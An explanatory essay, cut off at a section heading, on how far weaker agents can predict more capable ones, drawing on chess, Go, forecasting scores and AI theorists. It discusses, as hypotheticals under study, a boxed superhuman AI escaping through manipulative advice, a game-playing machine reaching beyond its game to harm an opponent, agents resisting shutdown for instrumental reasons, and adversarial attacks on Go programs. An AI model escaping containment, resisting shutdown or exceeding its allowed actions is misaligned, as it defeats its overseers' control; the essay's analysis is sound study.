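# Can bounded agents anticipate what more capable systems will do?

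## What does it mean to anticipate a more capable system?

To anticipate a system is to say in advance, and with good reason, what it will do or what will result. People do this well with lifts and thermostats, and fairly well with one another. It is harder when the system is better than the forecaster at the task in question. A weak chess player cannot predict which move a grandmaster will choose, but would still bet on who wins. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and, early on, science-fiction writers have all worked on versions of this problem. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one, because companies now build systems that outperform their makers at some tasks. Societies also face the question of whether people who can see where such a technology is leading can still choose a different outcome.

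### Bounded agents and more capable ones

A *bounded agent* is a reasoner with limited time, memory, data and computing power. Every person and every computer is one. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed a model of a chooser with only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. This chooser was meant to replace the textbook "economic man", who knew his options, had settled preferences and could calculate which option would serve him best. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry.

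Chess shows how bounds limit what an agent can examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He then tried a shortcut on two positions. He looked first for outcomes that were clearly won, then examined only the moves that might lead to them, which left fewer than 100 lines. A player who uses this shortcut doesn't learn what the other lines contain.

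The player can see the whole board and knows the rules, but doesn't know everything that follows from them. Most formal theories of decision assume *logical omniscience*, the philosophers' term for knowing everything that follows from what one already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to obey such a theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A bounded agent may therefore be unsure of things that its own knowledge already settles. A stronger system can surprise it without having any secret information, simply by working out more of what follows from the same facts.

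Here, *more capable* means better at reaching a given kind of result in a given domain. A pocket calculator is more capable than its owner at long division and at nothing else. This definition doesn't require an overall ranking of minds, which probably doesn't exist. It depends on results, not methods, which fits how people use the word. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of believing that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than some "Mr. G". Someone who believes this expects Kasparov to win their game, but the belief implies nothing definite about his next move.

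### Four things one might predict

Simon's model separates the options open to a chooser, the states that may follow, and the value the chooser puts on each state. Forecasters also need to separate actions from outcomes. Suppose a power company lets a program buy its electricity on the wholesale market. An *action prediction* is a forecast of the bids the program will enter on Tuesday morning. An *outcome prediction* is a forecast of what the bids will bring about, for instance that the company will pay less for electricity this year than it did when it used human buyers.

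Someone may be good at predicting a system's actions but bad at predicting its results, or the reverse. A clerk who has studied a bidding program's habits might guess most of its bids without knowing whether they make money, while a manager who has watched it profit for three years may correctly predict a fourth profitable year but be unable to guess a single bid.

Both the clerk and the manager rely on the past. A long record helps predict *behaviour in new conditions*, such as a shortage of a kind the program's makers never simulated or a change in the market's rules, only to the extent that those conditions resemble the old ones. Capability adds another difficulty. Simon allowed for choosers who consider only some of the options open to them. Forecasters have the same limit, and a more capable system may well consider options they have missed. For example, a clever buyer of electricity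 might find a loophole that nobody at the company knew about.

A forecast can also be about the *course of a technology*, such as whether programs of this kind will handle most electricity trading in ten years, what they will cost, and who will control them. Studying one program can't answer these questions, because the answers depend on engineers, investors, courts and governments, and on people who read the forecast and change their plans because of it. Evidence also comes more slowly, since a forecaster can check thousands of predicted bids in a month but may wait a decade to check one prediction about a technology.

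An argument about one of these objects of prediction may not apply to the others. A proof that nobody can predict a system's exact moves doesn't show that nobody can predict the result, and a good record of predicting results in the laboratory doesn't show that such predictions will be accurate outside it. A fair part of the disagreement over whether advanced AI is "unpredictable" is probably between people who are thinking of different objects.

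### When is a forecast any good?

Bounded agents are rarely certain, so their forecasts should be probabilities. A single result seldom shows whether such a forecast was right or wrong. The usual first test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen.

Calibration can be easy to achieve. Suppose a forecaster considers many chess positions in which the player has exactly 20 legal moves, and gives each move a 5 per cent chance. The player must make exactly one of the 20, so the moves given a 5 per cent chance are played exactly 5 per cent of the time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing who is playing or even how to play. But the forecasts are nearly worthless, because they do not favour any move over another.

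A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Statisticians call informativeness *sharpness*, meaning the concentration of probability on few possibilities. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) used a simulation to show that a calibration check can completely miss differences in sharpness. The simulation compared several artificial forecasters over 10,000 rounds. One knew the current state of the simulated "weather" and issued the best possible forecast. Another ignored the current state and always issued the long-run average, which had twice the variance. Both passed a standard calibration check. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

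A single number can reward both virtues. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau supplied the best-known one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the probability stated for each possible result, subtracted 1 if that result occurred and 0 if it did not, squared the differences and added them up. The score is the average of these sums over all occasions:

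P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the probability stated for result j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 or 0 according to what happened. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. (Many later writers count only the event itself when there are two possible results, which halves the score and makes 1 the worst.)

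For the chess forecaster who gives 5 per cent to each of the 20 moves, the sum is 0.95² for the move played plus 19 × 0.05² for the rest, or 0.95. Suppose another forecaster gives 60 per cent to one move, spreads the other 40 per cent evenly over the remaining 19, and picks the right move 60 per cent of the time. This forecaster averages about 0.63. Both are calibrated, but the second has the better score, since lower is better. In Brier's own example, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19, while a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could have scored 0.42 at best.

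Brier had a further worry, which was that forecasters play the system and announce whatever the scoring favours instead of what they believe. A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation: whoever states their true beliefs gets the best expected score. The Brier score is proper, and for two possible results the reason takes one line. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p, but announces q, expects a score of

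2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 80 per cent expects a score of 0.32 if they report that belief and 0.40 if they say rain is certain.

Scoring predictions requires many cases. It works for chess moves, rainy days and thousands of tasks given to a computer program. It works badly for an event that happens once, such as the arrival of a technology that changes everything after it, because there will only ever be one result to score.

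### Where the question came from

The modern form of the question began with a rejection slip. In 1966, the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about amplified intelligence by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The obvious sequel would have been about the first amplified human. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar and sent it to the editor John Campbell. *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's recollection of Campbell's reply, which began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise.

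Campbell's objection was narrow. It concerned only actions, because a novelist has to write what the character says and does, line by line. Writers can also partly get around it. According to *Vinge's Law*, the science-fiction author Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author can easily make a character think faster than the author does, but making one think more deeply is much harder.

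The statistician I. J. Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

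*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) predicts what the first such machine would be like, but not its successors. Good thought the first machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that a theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Today's leading AI systems are indeed artificial neural networks. But Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and none did.

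Vinge combined the two lines of thought. He told the online magazine Strange Horizons that he first used the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He gave his fullest statement of the idea in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He described the singularity as a point at which people must throw out their old models. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first because their job was to extrapolate in detail. More and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future", and the wall kept moving closer to the present.

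That is a far bigger claim than Campbell's. People might know something about a superhuman character's world even if nobody can write the character's lines. Vinge's own essay contains forecasts about what lies behind the wall, including one about the plan to lock up a superhuman machine and consult it safely. Imagine, he wrote, that you are the prisoner and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Whether or not his argument is sound, Vinge predicted the outcome, escape, without predicting the advice that would lead to it. Several people who replied to him in 1998 also thought he had made the future seem harder to predict than it is.

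Vinge recognized that the jailers' problem involves only a difference in speed, and that other differences might matter more. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. A forecaster with enough time could retrace the steps of a system that is merely faster, at least afterwards, but extra time may not help if the system thinks thoughts of a kind that the forecaster cannot have.

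In the essay, Vinge also argued that competition between nations and companies made the singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all. He nevertheless insisted that people start it and "have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push might not be clear. But if nothing past the singularity can be foreseen, nobody has grounds for preferring one push to another. To steer, people must be able to foresee at least some outcomes, even if they can't foresee the actions that lead to them.

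Vinge's window is still open in late 2026, and whether people or machines are more capable depends on the domain. Programs have been stronger than any human at chess and Go for years. General-purpose AI systems now outdo most people at hard mathematical problems with checkable answers, at much everyday programming and at finding flaws in software. Skilled people remain better at most manual trades and at open-ended research, where somebody has to choose the question and judge whether the answer is worth having. Even within an ordinary job, people can be better at some tasks and AI systems at others. A programmer who asks such a system for a thousand lines of code may understand the software's purpose better than the system does, but still be unable to predict how it will write the next function.

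## Why can we predict that a stronger player will win but not how?

In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game match. Its programmers couldn't have said beforehand what it would play on move 23, but they knew it would try to win and had reason to think it might. A short argument partly explains why they couldn't predict its moves, and chess ratings show how much confidence about the result is reasonable.

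### The copying argument

Suppose that a chess player called Anna claims to know what Deep Blue will do.

1. In every position, Anna can say which move Deep Blue would make, and can say it before her own clock runs out.
2. Anna can then play that move herself.
3. Anyone who plays Deep Blue's move in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. Anna doesn't play as well as Deep Blue.

If Anna is the weaker player, and nothing stops her from copying the moves she foresees, then she can't foresee all of her opponent's moves.

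Arbital was an online encyclopaedia that covered AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Its entry *Vinge's Principle* draws the general conclusion that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is related to the rule that authors can't write characters cleverer than themselves. It means that programmers who want a chess program to play better than they do must give up the ability to work out its moves in their heads.

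Copying a stronger player's moves is easy in chess because anyone can move a piece, but a tennis spectator might foresee every shot a champion will attempt and still be unable to hit any of them. The argument therefore applies only where choosing an action takes skill but carrying it out is trivial.

The time limit also matters. A reader who commented on the Arbital entry objected that people could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all of its calculations by hand on paper. This is possible in principle, but suppose a machine examines 100 million positions a second. A person who took one second over each position would need more than three years to reproduce one second of the machine's work. The reader accepted that this was unfeasible, and suggested that Vinge's principle applies to such machines only under a time limit. That seems right, so the argument has Anna answer before her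 clock runs out.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has turned the copying argument into a proof about *superintelligence*, meaning a system smarter than any person. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

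The proof rules out predicting every action, but it is compatible with predicting nearly every action. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. The title of the published version of *Unpredictability of AI* also refers to the impossibility of predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent.

A much weaker player could predict 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves, because one bad move can lose the game. If Anna copies 39 excellent moves and then leaves her queen where a pawn can take it, she will probably lose. The copying argument therefore barely limits how accurate a weaker player's predictions could be on average, and only evidence can show how accurate people are. The argument also suggests that the moves a forecaster gets wrong may be the ones that decide the game, since anybody can predict an obvious recapture.

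The proof also assumes that the predictor works by reasoning. A beginner who has a copy of a chess program on a phone can learn the program's next move by running the copy, provided that it has the same settings and computing time and that the program doesn't pick moves at random. The beginner and the phone together are then as good as the program, although the beginner is no better at chess. This is consistent with the definition, which compares the superintelligence only with people who don't have one to help them. Arbital deals with this case by adding the words "without machine aid". Running a copy may be of little use for predicting a dangerous system, because the copy could carry the same risk that the prediction was meant to avoid, and it must receive the same inputs as the original.

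Simple games are another exception. People who know the basic strategy of noughts and crosses never lose, so no machine can be better at it than they are, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. The proof can't start, because it needs a predictor who is worse than the system. (Even here, matching a player's strength doesn't reveal the player's choices. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides then play correctly, and nothing in the strategy tells you which one your opponent prefers.)

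My last doubt about the proof concerns the word "smart", because Yampolskiy treats capability as a single scale. Someone who predicts all of a system's chess moves has matched it at chess, but not necessarily at anything else. His contradiction arises only if the person can predict the system's decisions in every domain, so a superintelligence could be entirely predictable in some domains. A system can also be surprising without being superior. Yampolskiy himself quotes Arbital's description of a program that is less competent than a person overall but searches among options that people handle badly. This example fits poorly with his rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the system and the predictor, as does a roulette wheel, which nobody can predict even though it has no intelligence.

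Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which limits what any general method can decide about programs, but that is a separate argument that doesn't depend on which agent is smarter.

### How often do people and chess programs choose the same move?

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) puts a bright beginner at 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a world championship contender at 2800.

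In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) collected tournament games between players with nearly equal ratings and had Rybka 3, the top program of its day, rank the available moves in each position. They left out the first eight turns and any position in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2700 played Rybka's first choice 56.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 53.1 per cent at 2500, 46.1 per cent at 2000 and 42.9 per cent at 1600.

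The players weren't trying to predict Rybka. Still, someone who guesses that a program will play the move they would play themselves should be right about 56.3 per cent of the time in positions like these, and might do better by considering how programs differ from people. That is far better than picking a legal move at random, but it is not enough to predict a whole game. If the turns are independent, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row correctly at that rate is about one in ten billion.

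Regan and Haworth limited how far the program looked ahead, and estimated that it played at a rating between 2650 and 2700, so it wasn't superhuman in this test. The best players in the sample were about as strong as the program, but they chose a different move more than 40% of the time. A gap in ability therefore can't explain a good part of the unpredictability. Other causes may include positions with several moves of nearly equal value, where two equally strong players may have different tastes.

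Kenneth Regan has used such figures to detect cheats. The model in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* gives a probability to each legal move for a player with a particular rating, and projects how often that player should agree with a chess program. Someone who agrees much more often may be secretly getting moves from a program. This test applies the copying argument by treating unusually good agreement by a weak player as a sign of machine aid. Regan warns against treating such agreement as proof. He puts the prior likelihood of cheating in face-to-face chess at between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000, so if an excess would arise by chance in one case in 5,000, coincidence is at least as good an explanation as cheating.

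A stronger player can also find a weaker one hard to predict. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested chess programs on games from the website Lichess, using about 500,000 positions for each of nine levels of human skill. Stockfish, then the computer world champion, chose the human's move in only 33 to 41 per cent of cases. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero (a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself), did so in 46 per cent at best.

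They then trained neural networks of a similar design to predict the move a person was most likely to make, using 12 million human games for each skill level. These models, called Maia, predicted up to 52.9 per cent of moves correctly, and each version did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Versions of Stockfish weakened to an amateur's level didn't show this pattern. The strongest Stockfish version tested predicted the moves of almost all players, including weak ones, better than the weaker versions did. When the researchers let Maia look ahead before answering, as strong chess programs do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

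Playing well is therefore not enough to predict a weak player, because a forecaster also needs to know that player's habits and mistakes. The copying argument is consistent with this. It implies that anyone who could perfectly predict a strong player could play just as well, but not that a strong player can predict others.

Maia is now an old model. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced its separate versions with a single model for all skill levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) added predictions of when people stop to think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25 per cent improvement over its baseline, Maia.

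### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

*Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a weak player would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an unknown "Mr. G". In a more precise thought experiment, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves on every turn. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its move at random using your probabilities. If you give a knight move 30 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 30 per cent of the time.

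On any single turn, the two machines are equally predictable to you, because you assign each possible move the same probability for both and so expect the same Brier score. Yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue, while you'd have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

Suppose that on each turn your list gives a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that are actually serious blunders. RandomBlue will play one of them on about one turn in 20, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. You gave these moves 5 per cent because you couldn't tell which of the strange-looking moves were blunders and which were brilliant. Deep Blue mostly can, so it hardly ever plays the blunders.

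How well RandomBlue plays therefore depends on how much you know. If you give each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance, your forecast is perfectly calibrated, as we saw, but RandomBlue will move at random and a beginner could beat it. It would play exactly like Deep Blue if you knew Deep Blue's every move. This extends the copying argument to partial knowledge. It also shows why your beliefs about individual moves don't determine your belief about the result. If you could work out everything that follows from the rules of chess, you'd know which moves were blunders and could rule them out. Bounded agents can't, so they need a separate reason to expect Deep Blue to win, such as its record.

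An unexpected move also means different things from the two machines. Imagine that Deep Blue could give up a bishop for no reason that you can see. You think there is a 2 per cent chance that the sacrifice wins in some way you've missed, and a 98 per cent chance that it just loses a bishop. If it does win, you expect Deep Blue to play it 90 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, you expect Deep Blue to make such a mistake one time in a thousand. Your probability of seeing the sacrifice is then

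0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.019,

and RandomBlue plays it with the same probability of 1.9 per cent.

Now suppose the player sacrifices the bishop. If the player is Deep Blue, the chance that the sacrifice wins rises from 2 per cent to 0.018/0.019, or about 95 per cent. If the player is RandomBlue, the chance is still 2 per cent, because RandomBlue chooses by lottery and would have made the move equally often whether it was good or bad. The move is equally surprising from either player, but you should be alarmed if Deep Blue makes it and pleased if RandomBlue does, since RandomBlue's sacrifice will probably fail.

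Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so when it passes over the move you thought best, it must rate the move it chose at least as high. Your favourite might be worse than you believed. But for Deep Blue to choose a move you considered very unlikely, that move has to beat all its rivals, which normally requires it to be much better than it looked.

All of this depends on Deep Blue's judgement being better than yours. If you thought it would play a losing sacrifice one time in 50 instead of one in 1,000, the same calculation would give only a 48 per cent chance that the move wins.

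*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure of a capable agent's actions while being confident of their result. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. This balance is less weird given that you need to know a lot about the position to predict a move, but mainly need to know which player is better to predict the result.

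### How confident should the bet be?

Elo ratings turn "who is better" into a number. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, give the formula for the weaker player's expected score. For the stronger player it becomes

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between the two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. With a gap of 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. These aren't quite probabilities of winning, because someone can score 0.91 on average by winning most games and drawing the rest.

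The only input is the difference in ratings. Nobody has to know which opening the players will choose or what either of them will do on move 23. Here are the agreement figures of Regan and Haworth for 2006 to 2009 again, next to what the formula implies for a game against a player at 2700:

| Player's rating | Moves that match the program's first choice | Expected score against a player at 2700 |
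|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.50 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.24 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.017 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.002 |

Agreement about moves falls by less than a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while the result of the game goes from a toss-up to a near certainty. A club player and a grandmaster would choose the same move in many positions, but the positions where they differ are enough to decide the game.

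The formula is approximate. Regan and colleagues note that weaker players score a few percentage points more than it predicts, which they attribute, following earlier work, to uncertainty in the ratings. It also forecasts results over many games, so a small rating gap justifies little confidence about a single game. Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, which would correspond to a rating gap of only about 60 points, too small for its programmers to have been sure of winning.

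Today's programs are much further ahead. Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544, which is 744 points above world championship level, and the formula converts this into an expected score of 0.986. That figure is rough because programs earn such ratings mainly by playing other programs, but few people would now expect the human to win.

### What the bet takes for granted

Betting on the stronger player relies on conditions that are easy to forget because chess normally satisfies them. One is that you know the player's goal. If a parent sets a strong chess program to lose narrowly to a child, the program's skill makes it more likely to lose, and anyone who bet on it because of its rating will lose money.

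The player must also be superior in the domain that decides the result, which can be wider than it looks. Arbital describes a hypothetical noughts-and-crosses machine that turns some of its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The machine could at best have drawn on the board. Knowing everything about noughts and crosses wouldn't help someone foresee this, because the machine's actions are outside the game.

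Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't foresee all of its possible strategies. Like capability, this depends on the domain. Arbital gives the example of a novice playing against a modern chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can confidently rule out some actions in the wider world, such as knocking the board over.

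In the worse case, *strong* cognitive uncontainability, an agent uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital compares this to showing someone from the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand a scheme to run cool river water over the surfaces of a house, but they couldn't work out from what they know why the machine in the sketch should cool anything.

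With Deep Blue, you can at least list the legal moves and assign each a probability. Outside chess, a forecaster can't assign a probability to an option they have never thought of, so there may be no list for a RandomBlue to draw from. The forecaster can still sometimes predict the outcome. If the eleventh-century householder had watched a stranger cool 50 houses without understanding how, he could sensibly bet that the fifty-first would be cool by evening.

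But the bet is only about the temperature, not how noisy the house will be or what will leak out of the machine. Similarly, you can predict that Stockfish will beat you without knowing how many pieces will be left at the end. Nobody cares about that in chess, but Yampolskiy observes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and thinks the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. Even if "the great majority" is too strong, being confident that a system will reach its goal doesn't let us predict what else it will do on the way, unless the goal covers that too.

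Finally, the stronger player must have no weakness that the opponent can exploit but the forecaster doesn't know about. Ordinary results can't rule out such a weakness, as the best Go programs have shown.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory and each other's stones. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, so much of the skill is in judging which groups are safe. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human in normal play.

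*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. Their best-known method is the *cyclic attack*, in which the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it's too late. The attacking program won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, according to later work by some of the same researchers. More search didn't reliably protect KataGo, which could still lose when it used up to ten million search steps per move.

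The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it usually beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe this situation because they give each player a single number, which implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If KataGo were rated 400 points above the amateurs and the amateurs 400 points above the attacker, the formula would give KataGo an expected score of 0.99 against the attacker, but KataGo actually scored about 0.03.

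The attacker's method also uses the exception to Vinge's principle. During training it played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to find out how KataGo would reply. It could therefore predict a much stronger player's moves with machine aid. It used these predictions to find positions in which KataGo's moves were bad, since copying the moves would have got it an even game at best. A strong Go player on the research team then learned to carry out the attack without machine aid and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

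In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair this weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the most obvious one, starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. This worked against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that used a larger ring, and it won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another attacker led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 version, though it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

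The researchers next had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman. When the defender used 4,096 steps, the same attacker won only 4 per cent of games, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent at 65,536 steps.

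Their remaining hypothesis was that KataGo's type of neural network was at fault, because it processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. They built a strong Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, but it lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, since a program that only plays against itself may never encounter such a strange strategy.

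The defences increased the compute needed to find new attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but none of their defended programs became as hard to fool as a human player, who can easily deal with these rings.

KataGo will beat nearly anyone who plays normal Go, so betting on it is still reasonable. The forecast that it will win fails against an opponent who has searched for a weakness, especially one who has practised against a copy. A forecaster couldn't have foreseen this from KataGo's record against everyone else, because none of them had played the way such an opponent does.

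## What can be predicted about a capable agent whose goals are unknown?

People could bet on Deep Blue because they knew it was trying to win. In 1998, several writers argued about how much people could predict about a machine if they knew it was extremely capable but didn't know what it was for. They were replying to Vinge's 1993 essay, which claimed that people can't see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

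### A fog instead of a wall

Vinge thought superhuman minds would be as far beyond people's understanding as people are beyond a goldfish's. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a large gap in intelligence doesn't by itself prevent understanding. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and have learned a good deal from science about how minds in general work, so they should be able to understand much about more capable minds. Hanson allowed that the best account of such minds might use concepts nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't learn them. He expected the view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual".

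This argument gives more reason to think people could understand such a mind than to think they could predict it. A commentator may explain a brilliant sacrifice ten minutes after Deep Blue plays it and still be just as surprised by the next one.

Vinge softened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable", though he still thought that higher technologies might allow radically different styles of thought. Hanson had few objections, and wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants in a billion years are very hard to picture. Their remaining disagreement was about timing, because Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

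The physicist Michael Nielsen used a weaker standard for prediction. He considered an event predictable to some degree if we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability. Nielsen thought people could at least rule out some futures. For example, relativity makes it very unlikely that any machine will send signals faster than light. New limits can also be derived from old theories. In 1982, physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

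Computer science supplies limits too. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what a huge circuit will output from a compressed description of it. No deterministic algorithm can solve every case efficiently, however clever its designer. (Nielsen thought this was proved for quantum computers as well, but that is still an open question.)

These exclusions apply to every agent, whatever its goals, but leave many futures open. Nielsen admitted that the limits he listed were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

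### The track hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have the technology to rearrange the world to suit its values. Its makers would choose those values, and it wouldn't later change the most fundamental ones. The world should therefore settle into whatever state contains the most of what the superintelligence values. Since the influential people of the time will probably hold only a few different values, a forecaster would have only a few end states to consider. Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis* because once events are on a track, they will follow it to its end.

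Yampolskiy quotes this passage in his survey of what may be predictable about AI, along with a more specific forecast from Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation spreading through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

The track hypothesis assumes that a superintelligence would end up in charge. Nielsen doubted this, writing that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything and giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. The hypothesis also assumes that the makers get the values right. In 1998 Bostrom thought that unintended values would require a serious mistake, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build a superintelligence that only wanted to make park benches. He later became less sure that good intentions would be enough. In *The Superintelligent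 Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of π is probably easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. If so, knowing what the makers want isn't enough to predict what their machine will want.

### Three routes to a prediction

*The Superintelligent Will* begins with the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely, but it means a forecaster can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence alone. Bostrom described three other ways to predict what the machine would try to do.

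One basis for prediction is *design competence*. If designers can give an agent a particular goal that it will keep, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent agent will do so more resourcefully. But the developers of today's large AI models adjust billions of numerical settings until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and must then study its behaviour to find out what they have made. Their stated intentions are still useful evidence. Someone who reads a company's description of how its model should behave can predict many of the model's answers to ordinary requests, but has less evidence about how it will answer kinds of requests the developers never considered.

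Another basis for prediction is *inheritance*. A detailed digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after it was enhanced, though Bostrom warned that copying or enhancement could easily corrupt them. Today's language models aren't copies of brains, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so people can often guess how a model will continue a conversation by thinking about how a person would. This is inheritance only in a weak sense, because the writing comes from people with very different motives, and a model can imitate them without sharing those motives.

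A forecaster who knows neither the designers' plan nor a human template can still use *convergent instrumental reasons*. Agents with very different final goals may want some of the same things along the way, as a baker and a burglar may both want a van. The argument requires an agent that pursues goals, can recognize what would help achieve them, and is in a situation where those things do help. A model that answers one question and stops has little use for extra resources. The argument applies better to AI agents that work on long tasks, where money, computing power or not being switched off could affect whether they finish.

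### The argument for instrumental convergence

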